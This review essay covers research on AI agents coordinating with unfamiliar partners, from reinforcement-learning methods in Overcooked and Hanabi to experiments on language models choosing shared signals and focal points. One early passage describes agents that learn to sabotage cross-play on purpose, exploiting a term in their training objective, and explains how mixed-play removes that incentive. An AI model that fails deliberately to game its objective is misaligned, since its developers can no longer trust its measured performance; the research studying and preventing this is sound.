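A population is useful only if its members differ in ways that matter. Some methods reward policies for choosing different actions, but two cooks who carry onions along different routes may still work together perfectly well. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, treat conventions as different only if they do badly together. Their algorithm, CoMeDi, adds conventions one at a time. Each new convention πₙ maximises

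J(πₙ, πₙ) − α J(πₙ, π\*) + β J_M(πₙ, π\*),

where π\* is whichever earlier convention works best with πₙ, and J_M is a correction called mixed-play.

Suppose many policies lead to a payoff of S and all work with each other, while a single policy that is incompatible with them leads to G. Once the first convention has settled on S, the second term reduces the score of another S convention to S − S = 0 when α = 1, but the incompatible policy still scores G. CoMeDi therefore finds the G policy next, whereas methods that reward different actions typically keep producing versions of S.

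Without the correction, agents can exploit the second term through sabotage. For example, one cook puts a plate in an odd place, where its training partner has learned to pick it up. If nobody picks up the plate, the cook stops working because its partner must be a stranger. The pair still scores well in self-play but poorly in cross-play, even with a partner whose convention divides the cooking in the same way.

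Mixed-play removes the incentive to fail deliberately. Each practice episode begins with a random number of steps whose actions come from a mixture of self-play and cross-play. The episode then switches to self-play without warning, and the agent learns only from what happens after the switch. The agent can therefore no longer tell from a plate left on the counter whether it will gain by failing.

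Sarkar and colleagues tested the correction in a game played on a line with five positions. Two players move at the same time and do best if they land on the same position. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. The first convention scored 1.37 with a hand-written partner that favours the right and 0.38 with one that favours the left. The table shows the results for the second convention.

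| β | Self-play | Cross-play with first convention | Cross-play games with a step off the line | With left-leaning partner | With right-leaning partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 1.13 | −0.66 |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 1.27 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 1.23 | 0.16 |

At β = 0.5, the second convention is flawless in self-play and works well with the partner that the first one handled badly. At β = 1, it makes the same moves as the first convention in 24% of their games, so too much correction brings back the redundancy the method was meant to remove.

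### Preparing for a partner who may let you down

Designers can also make an agent cautious about its partner without building a population. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, imagine an adversary who can replace the partner's policy x with another policy p, but pays more the further p is from x. A strategically risk-averse player values an action a at

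min over p of [U(a, p) + (1/τ) KL(p, x)],

where U is the expected payoff and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p is from x. This minimum equals −(1/τ) log E[exp(−τu)], where u is the payoff and the average is over the partner's real policy. When τ is close to zero, it is the ordinary expected payoff. As τ grows, it approaches the worst case. In training, a second network plays the adversary, and the agent learns to do well against it.

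Qu and colleagues' main result about partners concerns free-riding, where one player leaves the effort to the other. In the two-player games it covers, both players receive a shared reward, but each player's effort cost is subtracted only from their own payoff, so these are not strictly common-payoff games. Qu and colleagues prove that, for any δ > 0, the two players' effort costs differ by at most δ in every equilibrium once τ exceeds C/δ², where C depends on the game and on how randomly the players act.

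In their example, both players get 1 if at least one of them works, and working costs the worker 0.4. Suppose a player's partner works 95% of the time. Working always yields 0.6, while idling yields 0.95 on average, so an ordinary player idles. At τ = 10, idling is worth only −0.1 × log(0.95e⁻¹⁰ + 0.05) ≈ 0.30, so the player works. This result depends on the small chance that the partner will idle, because the adversary could change nothing if the partner were certain to work.

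The result looks less attractive if both players bear all the costs. The payoff is then 0.6 if one player works, 0.2 if both work and 0 if neither does, so the team does best when only one works. With the same 95% partner, a player at τ = 10 still idles, but at τ = 20 working is worth 0.20 and idling 0.15. Two players at τ = 20 would usually both work and get 0.2, a third of the 0.6 they could have had.

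The experiments show a similar contrast. In a kitchen task that penalized each agent for its own movements, independent PPO always produced pairs in which one agent avoided moving, and two idle agents from different runs achieved little together. Risk-averse agents shared the work and received more reward. In Tag, where two chasers share the reward for catching a runner, risk aversion slightly lowered scores with training partners but raised them with new ones. It also made cross-play more stable in a reduced version of Hanabi.

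### What the rules require and what convention adds

An agent that meets many partners in the same game shouldn't have to relearn the game each time. Suppose two players must pull the same lever to earn a reward. When a green light is on, only lever 1 works, so every competent partner pulls it. When a red light is on, levers 1 and 2 both work, and partners differ in which one they pull.

Andy Shih and colleagues built this distinction into an agent's network in 2021. A shared module learns how the best reply in each situation varies across partners. A smaller module for each partner learns that partner's habits. With a new partner, the agent keeps the shared module and trains only a new partner module, so it would need to learn only what the newcomer does on red. It can also reuse a familiar partner's module on a new task.

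In Hanabi, researchers can directly measure how much players gain from hints beyond their literal meaning. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculate the probability that a card will fail when played, given only the hints and the visible cards. Suppose the hints show that a card is red or blue with a rank from 2 to 5, and only a red 2 or a blue 4 would succeed. If eight copies of the possible cards are still unseen and three of them would succeed, the literal probability of failure is 5/8. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate.

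Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap is zero over many games if the deck is fairly shuffled, the player uses only what the game has shown, and the partner's choices carry no information beyond their literal content. A partner who tends to hint at playable cards will also produce a positive gap, so a positive gap doesn't prove that the players share a convention.

| Who played the cards | Literal failure probability | Actual failures | Gap in percentage points |
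|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| People with the agent Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 |
| People with the agent Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 |
| People with the agent Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 |
| Rule-based agents with each other | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The human pairs came from an online site whose community publishes its conventions, so these players probably rely on conventions more than casual players do. The games with agents came from an earlier study of 228 people, in which the software picked one of the three agents at random for each game. Full and Intentional choose hints to prompt a particular action from the person, while Outer only supplies missing information. People took about the same literal risks with all three agents, but those risks succeeded far less often with Outer. Two participants made over half of the plays, but the difference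 also appeared when Fukushima and colleagues compared the same person's games with different agents.

People seem to expect hints to mean something, and their play suffers when a partner doesn't meet that expectation. When people played a card that no hint had pointed to, it failed 84% of the time with an agent as partner, although the literal probability of failure was only 72%. In human pairs, such cards failed 22% of the time, compared with a literal probability of 69%.

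With off-belief learning, which adds conventions level by level, the gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. Agents can therefore develop large gaps too, so a large gap between agents doesn't show that people could understand them.

### Stand-ins for human players

Dizdarević and colleagues built a standard test for agents meant to play Hanabi with people. They trained neural networks to imitate players in more than 101,000 two-player games from the same online site. Imitation alone was brittle because the training data included few of the situations that follow a mistake. The team therefore trained the networks further by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitated policy. In 63% of cases, the two resulting human proxies for the two-player game chose the same action as the real player, and in 82% that action was among their top two.

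Other researchers can use 1,858 of the two-player games for training and then play 1,000 games with the proxies, which stay on a private server. These are the initial results for the two-player game:

| Method | Human games used | Mean score | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best reply to an imitator | 1,858 | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 | 16 |
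| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 19 |
| Imitation, then self-play | 1,858 | 12.76 | 15 |
| Independent PPO | None | 10.16 | 14 |
| Imitation alone | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0 |

The best method uses no human data and was designed for zero-shot coordination. But a best reply to a model that imitates the full set of games scored 22.59, so methods that use human data can beat it when they have enough. Other-play's mean is far below its median, which suggests that it often works well with the proxies but sometimes loses all three lives and scores zero. Fictitious co-play did poorly despite a population of 144 partners, though Dizdarević and colleagues could train it only once.

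No live players took part. The proxies also learned from a community with elaborate conventions, so they don't represent a partner who has just read the rules.

### People in the kitchen

Much of the evidence from human players comes from Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a reward for each dish they deliver. Micah Carroll and colleagues made it a benchmark in 2019 and showed that agents trained by self-play do badly when paired with people. Self-play had produced excellent Go players, but Go is a two-player zero-sum game, and Lerer and Peysakhovich explain that an agent at an equilibrium of such a game is safe against any opponent. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee. Instead of self-play, Carroll and colleagues trained agents with a model that imitates people, the method that came second in the Hanabi test.

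Sarkar and colleagues had 25 people play with four agents in Coordination Ring, a kitchen where the cooks easily get in each other's way. An agent trained on CoMeDi's conventions scored 3.68 on average, compared with 2.48 for the version without mixed-play, 2.24 for a method that rewards different actions, and 2.08 for self-play. Expert human partners scored 3.25, and CoMeDi's lead over them was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

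Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create varied partners by penalising them for entering certain states. A partner trained with the reward

R(s, a, s′) − α if s′ is a blocked state, and R(s, a, s′) otherwise,

has to find another way to do the job. In practice the penalty grows gradually as the partner approaches the blocked state. The training program also learns to avoid blocking states that the task can't do without, such as picking up a plate. The main agent never sees which states are blocked. It trains half the time with copies of itself and half with these partners, for the ordinary reward.

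In Coordination Ring, independent PPO scored 287 in self-play and 41 in cross-play. Fictitious co-play scored 159 and 166, so its agents played about as well with strangers as with their training partners, but not very well with either. State blocking scored 333 in self-play and 316 in cross-play. Kang and colleagues then had 40 people play 35 one-minute games each, covering seven methods in five kitchens. The participants didn't know which method they were playing with, and the order varied. State blocking had the highest scores in all five kitchens, the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for teamwork.

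### Clashing conventions or unfamiliar situations?

These gains may come from exposure to a wider range of situations and have little to do with conventions. An agent trained by self-play encounters only the situations that it and its partner create. If a new partner leaves a plate on the wrong counter, the agent may fail only because it has never seen a plate there. Training with clumsy or varied partners would fix this even if it taught the agent nothing about choosing between conventions.

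In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by changing only where training episodes start. They paired agents from ten runs, saved some of the situations that arose, and had each agent continue its self-play training from those situations. No agent trained with a partner from another run.

| Kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play / cross-play | Extra starting situations: self-play / cross-play |
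|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

In the other two standard kitchens, ordinary self-play already had almost no gap. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination. This conclusion may be slightly too strong, because all ten agents drew on the same collection of situations, which could have led them to similar habits. A gap of 71 points also remained in Coordination Ring.

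The human studies fit this explanation fairly well. CoMeDi's first convention was the ordinary self-play policy, and 20 of the 25 participants followed it more than any other, yet the self-play agent scored worst with them. CoMeDi therefore probably gained much of its advantage by coping when people strayed from a familiar convention, although five participants mostly followed other conventions. Kang and colleagues likewise report that blocking states mainly changes the paths their partners take through the kitchen.

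To make conventions matter, Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens in which only one cook can see the recipe. In the first row of the table, that cook can reveal it by pressing a button, which carries a penalty. In the second, the cooks learn whether a dish was right only after delivering it. In the third, the only clue is which ingredients the informed cook puts in the pot. The numbers are cross-play scores in the simpler kitchen of each kind.

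| How the other cook can learn the recipe | Self-play training | Extra starting situations | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A button | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Feedback after delivery | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| The partner's ingredients | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |

The agents in the first two columns earned between 145 and 172 with their own partners. Extra situations helped considerably only in the third kitchen, where the ingredients reveal the dish. Even with them, the agents had negative scores in the other two kitchens, and no method came close to the scores of self-play pairs.

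An agent that acts sensibly in unfamiliar situations is still a better partner, because people often create such situations. But success in the original Overcooked is weak evidence that an agent can work out what an unfamiliar partner's signals mean. The evidence for state blocking is better in another game, in which four agents on a grid must each reach a different one of four goals. There are 24 ways to assign the goals, and agents from different training runs often choose conflicting ones. Independent PPO's score fell from 990 in self-play to 77 in cross-play and fictitious co-play's from 987 to 236, while state blocking's fell only from 982 to 957. However, all four agents can see where the others are heading, so this game tests whether an agent can yield to a partner whose plan is visible. Kang and colleagues did not test the method in a game where a partner has private information to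 convey.

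## Coordination between language-model agents

A language model can play a game it has never trained on, because it reads the rules as text. Players can use the names of the actions and the order in which they are listed as focal points. Models from different companies have learned from much of the same writing, so they may notice the same focal points. In a coordination problem from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to choose the same option as its counterpart at another hospital. It chose "Alpha", because that option came first in the alphabet and in the description.

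Other-play assumes that strangers have no shared names for their actions. Language models usually have such names, which makes it easier for them to pick the same option. Shared names help less when one player must convey something the other cannot see.

### Matching and differing

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models and 301 people twelve open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. Some only had to answer, some had to give the same answer as a partner, and some had to give a different one. People played with people and models with models. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

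| | No incentive | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |

Models match far more often than people, but they also agree far more often when they have no incentive to match. The incentive raises the match rate by 14 percentage points for copies of the same model, 16 for different models and 17 for people, so most of the models' advantage comes from similar default choices.

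Language models adjust their answers to the task. When models were asked to name any positive number, 6% of their answers were 1, compared with 79% when they had to match a partner's answer. But thinking about a partner can also lead a model away from the answer it would usually give, which can make agreement less likely. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 agreed 89% of the time when they had no incentive to match, but only 79% of the time when they were trying to.

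Similar habits hurt players when they must choose differently. In such games, copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B still agreed 93% of the time. When Ballestero and colleagues told models to list up to 100 answers and pick one at random, agreement between copies fell to 12%. Telling models that their partner was an exact copy made little difference on average. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in games between copies that had been told they were copies. Most models beat the Nash equilibrium baseline in most two-player games, but the open-weight models fell below it when the players had to choose different actions.

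Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave models the multiple-choice questions that Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. A group of Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models coordinated about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions, but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. When asked for the most culturally relevant option, the models matched or outperformed people. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list, although the order was random and its partner could see a different option first.

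### When the players know different things

Two models that answer the same question can match by having the same habits. If they have different information, each also has to work out what the other knows. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving two copies of a model a profession each and the same four words in random order. The copies had to choose the same word without communicating. For a tailor and a surgeon, the words were "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle".

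| Who knows the other's profession | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both | stitches | It relates to both professions |
| Only the tailor | scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring |
| Neither | bicycle | It relates to neither profession |

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models in 90 games each, using ten pairs of professions and three styles of prompt. The prompts told each player what the other knew.

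Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two conditions. When one player was informed, most of the other models did so in only 20% to 30% of games. These models ranged from Gemma 3 1B to Gemma 4 31B and included Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 14B. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word 6% of the time. The informed player usually caused the failure by choosing its own word or the shared one, as if its partner knew both professions.

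When neither player was informed, most models succeeded in 10% to 30% of games if prompted to think about their partner's knowledge, and almost never otherwise. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly without that instruction. Most failures came from players choosing the word for their own profession.

The words and payoffs are the same in all three conditions, so the drop in the second is good evidence that models have trouble tracking what a partner knows. The third condition is harder to interpret. A tailor who sees "scalpel" on the list can guess that the partner is a surgeon, and two players who both think this way might reasonably choose "stitches". Rocca and colleagues did not test people, so it isn't clear how many would choose "bicycle".

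### Opposite codes that both seem natural

Hayler and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. A text agent reads the rules and the current situation and chooses one action at a time. A code agent reads only the rules and writes a program containing a policy for each player. In the prompts, the researchers explained cross-play to both kinds of agent and told them to aim for a high cross-play score.

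In the cat-and-dog game, Alice can use a light to tell Bob which animal it is, or open the wall for a sure total of 5. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that neither code was better, then turned the light on for a cat, reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the light as a natural warning and guessed dog, so they scored −10.

Text agents could fail even when paired with copies of themselves. As Alice, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast turned the light on for either animal, so Bob could not infer the animal from the light, and pairs of copies averaged −0.75. GPT-5.2 opened the wall about 75% of the time and averaged 4.5 with a copy. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played as strangers should, opening the wall as Alice and bailing out as Bob if they saw only the light. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with about a trillion parameters, always turned the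 light on.

When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was a copy, it opened the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on, no matter which animal it saw. When two copies try to name the same city, they read the same question, so a shared habit produces a match. But Alice and Bob read different descriptions and make different choices, so Alice's habit in choosing signals helps only if Bob habitually reads each signal as the animal she sends it for.

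### Nine small games

The other eight games are variations on problems from earlier work:

- the cat-and-dog game over ten rounds, with levers instead of animals and shapes instead of the light, where always revealing the right lever earns 50 and a shared code can earn 100;
- the same ten-round game with buttons, where neither player knows at first which button shows Bob which shape;
- Tiny Hanabi, in which player 1's action can reveal a card to player 2, and a version of it with two equally good codes;
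- a brittle bridge and a narrow tunnel, where one player must let the other go first;
- a matrix game with several good combinations of row and column;
- five identical levers over ten rounds, numbered differently for each player.

The table gives average scores for programs written by five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. A failure is a score at or below a fixed threshold, such as 0 in the cat-and-dog game.

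| Game | One program's two halves | Two programs, same model | Different models | Failures, different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 | 51% |
| Ten rounds | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 | 39% |
| Ten rounds, buttons | 73.4 | 54.8 | 51.2 | 28% |
| Tiny Hanabi | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 | 31% |
| Tiny Hanabi, equal codes | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 | 3% |
| Brittle bridge | −185 | −86 | −147 | 18% |
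| Narrow tunnel | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 | 17% |
| Matrix game | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 7% |
| Five levers | 4.6 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 12% |

In most games, the two players score lower when they use halves of different programs than when they use the two halves of the same program. The bridge and lever games are exceptions, mainly because some programs played badly even when their own two halves were paired.

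In the ten-round game, the models' programs used sensible but incompatible codes. Grok 4.1 Fast paired shapes and levers in the order the prompt listed them, so a square meant the blue lever. Gemini 3 Pro sorted both lists alphabetically, so a circle meant blue. DeepSeek V3.2 used a square to mean "the same lever as last time". Each code works well when both partners use it, but programs from different models averaged about half of what they would have earned by always revealing the lever.

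### When names help and when they compete

In Tiny Hanabi, each player holds card 1 or card 2. Player 1 chooses A, B or C, and player 2 sees this choice before making their own. If both choose B, they always get 8. In one version, player 1 can also use A and C to signal which card they hold. There are two equally good codes for doing this, and either earns 10 if both players use it. Programs written by language models usually paired A with card 1 and C with card 2, and they averaged 9.53 even with programs from other models. A method that ignores names, such as other-play, would get only 8 because it has no way to choose between the two codes.

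In the original version, only the opposite code, with C for card 1 and A for card 2, guarantees 10. Some programs found this code, while others kept to alphabetical order, and the average between different models fell to 6.48.

Hayler and colleagues also built a game in which one lever pays 1.01, slightly more than the others, and another is marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5's programs chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro's reliably chose the one with the higher payoff. Players could coordinate using either rule, as long as both used the same one.

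An ordering that seems obvious can also have plausible alternatives. In the cat-and-dog game, some programs listed the signals as "on, off" and the animals as "cat, dog", so a lit bulb meant cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which put "off" first, so a lit bulb meant dog. Alphabetical order also varies by language. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Text agents did well in a game where everyday inference was enough. In this game, one player shows the other a card to indicate which of several cards is the target. Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always gave the hint a person would give, even when that hint shared no feature with the target. Code agents resorted to sorting the cards or counting positions, and did poorly.

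### More reasoning and newer models

Extra reasoning helped some models in the cat-and-dog game and hurt others. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.97 at medium and 0.86 at high, because it more often assumed that its partner shared its code. Hayler and colleagues report a similar decline for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores of 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 have standard errors of about 1, so they show no clear trend.

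For three newer models, Hayler and colleagues measured how often Alice opened the wall:

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6% | 0% | 26% |
| Medium | 6% | 13% | 46% |
| High | 11% | 74% | 49% |

More effort helped all three, but GPT-5.6 Sol still opened the wall much less often than the older GPT-5.2. Google's newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, opened the wall in all 20 of its games as Alice, whereas Gemini 3 Pro had relied on its own code.

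### Coordination-friendly definitions

Developers who want their agents to work with strangers could agree on a short text about how to coordinate and add it to every agent's prompt. Hayler and colleagues call such a text a coordination-friendly definition. It serves the same purpose as a shared learning rule for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Their handwritten version, which is close to a verbal statement of other-play, tells an agent to avoid any action that relies on a signalling code with an equally good alternative, or on roles that two interchangeable players could swap.

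The definition works very well in the cat-and-dog game. Hayler and colleagues paired Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in every combination, including each model with itself, for five games each. With the definition, every pair opened the wall and scored 5 in all its games. Without it, the average score was 3.3. When worked examples of good coordination from three other games replaced the definition, the average was 4.3.

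The next table shows text agents paired with copies of themselves in all nine games, with failure rates in brackets.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast | With definition | GPT-5.2 | With definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | −0.75 (53%) | 5.00 (0%) | 4.50 (9%) | 5.00 (0%) |
| Ten rounds | 95.8 (4%) | 50.0 (0%) | 82.7 (16%) | 50.0 (0%) |
| Ten rounds, buttons | 82.0 (8%) | 49.6 (4%) | 77.0 (14%) | 49.9 (2%) |
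| Tiny Hanabi | 7.38 (23%) | 8.22 (5%) | 8.92 (10%) | 7.64 (18%) |
| Tiny Hanabi, equal codes | 7.80 (21%) | 7.78 (3%) | 7.88 (20%) | 7.20 (13%) |
| Brittle bridge | −150 (14%) | −15.9 (30%) | −13.0 (10%) | −13.7 (10%) |
| Narrow tunnel | −5.6 (0%) | −5.9 (0%) | −8.9 (2%) | −8.4 (2%) |
| Matrix game | 0.62 (34%) | 0.97 (3%) | 0.78 (22%) | 0.84 (16%) |
| Five levers | 6.1 (2%) | 6.3 (2%) | 7.2 (2%) | 6.9 (2%) |

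The definition lowers the failure rate in six games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five for GPT-5.2, but it can also lower the agents' scores. In the ten-round game, agents given the definition revealed the lever every time and never formed a code. Grok 4.1 Fast gave up about 46 points on average to avoid a 4% risk of failure. On the bridge, its agents sometimes waited for each other to go first.

Code agents show the same trade-off. With the definition, the average score between different models rose from −0.51 to 4.46 in the cat-and-dog game but fell from 9.53 to 7.10 in Tiny Hanabi with equal codes, where alphabetical order had worked well.

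Hayler and colleagues also searched automatically for a better definition. GPT-5.4 proposed changes to the text, and the search kept versions that led Grok 4.1 Fast to write programs with high cross-play scores in the cat-and-dog and bridge games. The search selected a single sentence advising agents to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. This sentence helped Grok 4.1 Fast more than the handwritten version did when the model played as a text agent, and it modestly improved scores between programs written by different models.

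### Mixed teams in Hanabi

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models on full Hanabi with two to five players. The best averaged about 15 of 25 points. In one test, where agents had to keep their own notes on what each player knew, teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3 and teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9. Teams with one Grok-3-mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between. Ramesh and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because it comes from a single pair of models.

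Agents trained by self-play can lose most of their score when paired with unfamiliar partners, partly because they develop codes with their training partners. The language models in this test never trained together on the card game Hanabi. Their knowledge of the game comes from text they were trained on, much of which is probably the same, and they also had the same instructions.

The language models also have fewer points to lose from not sharing conventions. Off-belief learning scored about 21 without any conventions. Teams that score between 11 and 15 are well below that, so ordinary mistakes could account for most of their lost points. A stronger player makes fewer mistakes, so it can raise the score even if it shares no conventions with its teammates.

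The scoring rules also differ. Ramesh and colleagues let a team that ran out of lives keep its points, whereas studies of self-play agents usually give it zero. A clash of conventions that ends the game early therefore lowers the average less under Ramesh and colleagues' rule. Hayler and colleagues make this objection too. They also object that the strongest teams relied on software to work out what each card could be. That objection does not apply to the mixed teams, which had to work this out themselves.

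Conventions caused failures in Hayler and colleagues' smaller Hanabi, which has three colours, three ranks and one life. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro hinted which of GPT-5.2's cards were 1s, to point out a newly drawn, playable card. The hint also covered an older, useless 1. GPT-5.2 assumed that a partner would hint only at useful cards, played the older 1 and lost the game with a score of zero. The text agents scored well below the 7.7 out of 9 that high-entropy agents reach, and neither definition helped.

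The code agents' results suggest that self-play agents collapse with new partners because their policies are made for each other, whether by training or by design. A code agent writes both players' policies together, and its average score in the cat-and-dog game fell from 9.75 to −0.51 when its partner came from another model. Text agents have no partner matched to them in this way, so they do not lose one when paired with another model.

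### Three explanations of failure

A model may fail because it does not recognise that a code is arbitrary, because it reasons badly about its partner, or because two focal points compete. Hayler and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't isolate these causes, but some evidence favours one explanation over another.

GPT-5.2 described its reading of the light as natural, which suggests that it overlooked the alternative. Gemini 3 Pro recognised that the choice was arbitrary and signalled anyway, so recognising this is not enough to stop an agent from signalling. Signalling is worth the risk only if Bob is more than 75% likely to share the code. Gemini must have overestimated this probability or misjudged the gamble, if its written reasoning reflects how it chose. The success of the handwritten definition doesn't show which error Gemini made, because an agent can follow the definition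 and open the wall without thinking about Bob.

The best evidence of weak reasoning about the partner comes from Rocca and colleagues, who changed only what the players knew about each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost perfectly when one player was informed, and it is also the model that always opened the wall. This fits the idea that both tasks require the same skill, although one model is weak evidence. Good reasoning about the partner may not be enough, since Rocca and colleagues found many failed games in which the players correctly described each other's knowledge in their written reasoning.

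Competing focal points are easiest to identify in the game with the red arrow. Neither player has private information and only one lever has the highest payoff, so the failures can't come from an arbitrary code. But a player choosing between the arrow and the payoff still has to guess what the partner will do, so the focal-point explanation overlaps with weak reasoning about the partner.

A more direct test of the cat-and-dog failures would be to ask the model playing Alice, before it acts, how likely Bob is to read the light as Alice intends. If the model signals anyway after answering "about one half", the problem is how it weighs the risk, whereas an answer of "nine in ten" would place the problem in its beliefs about Bob.
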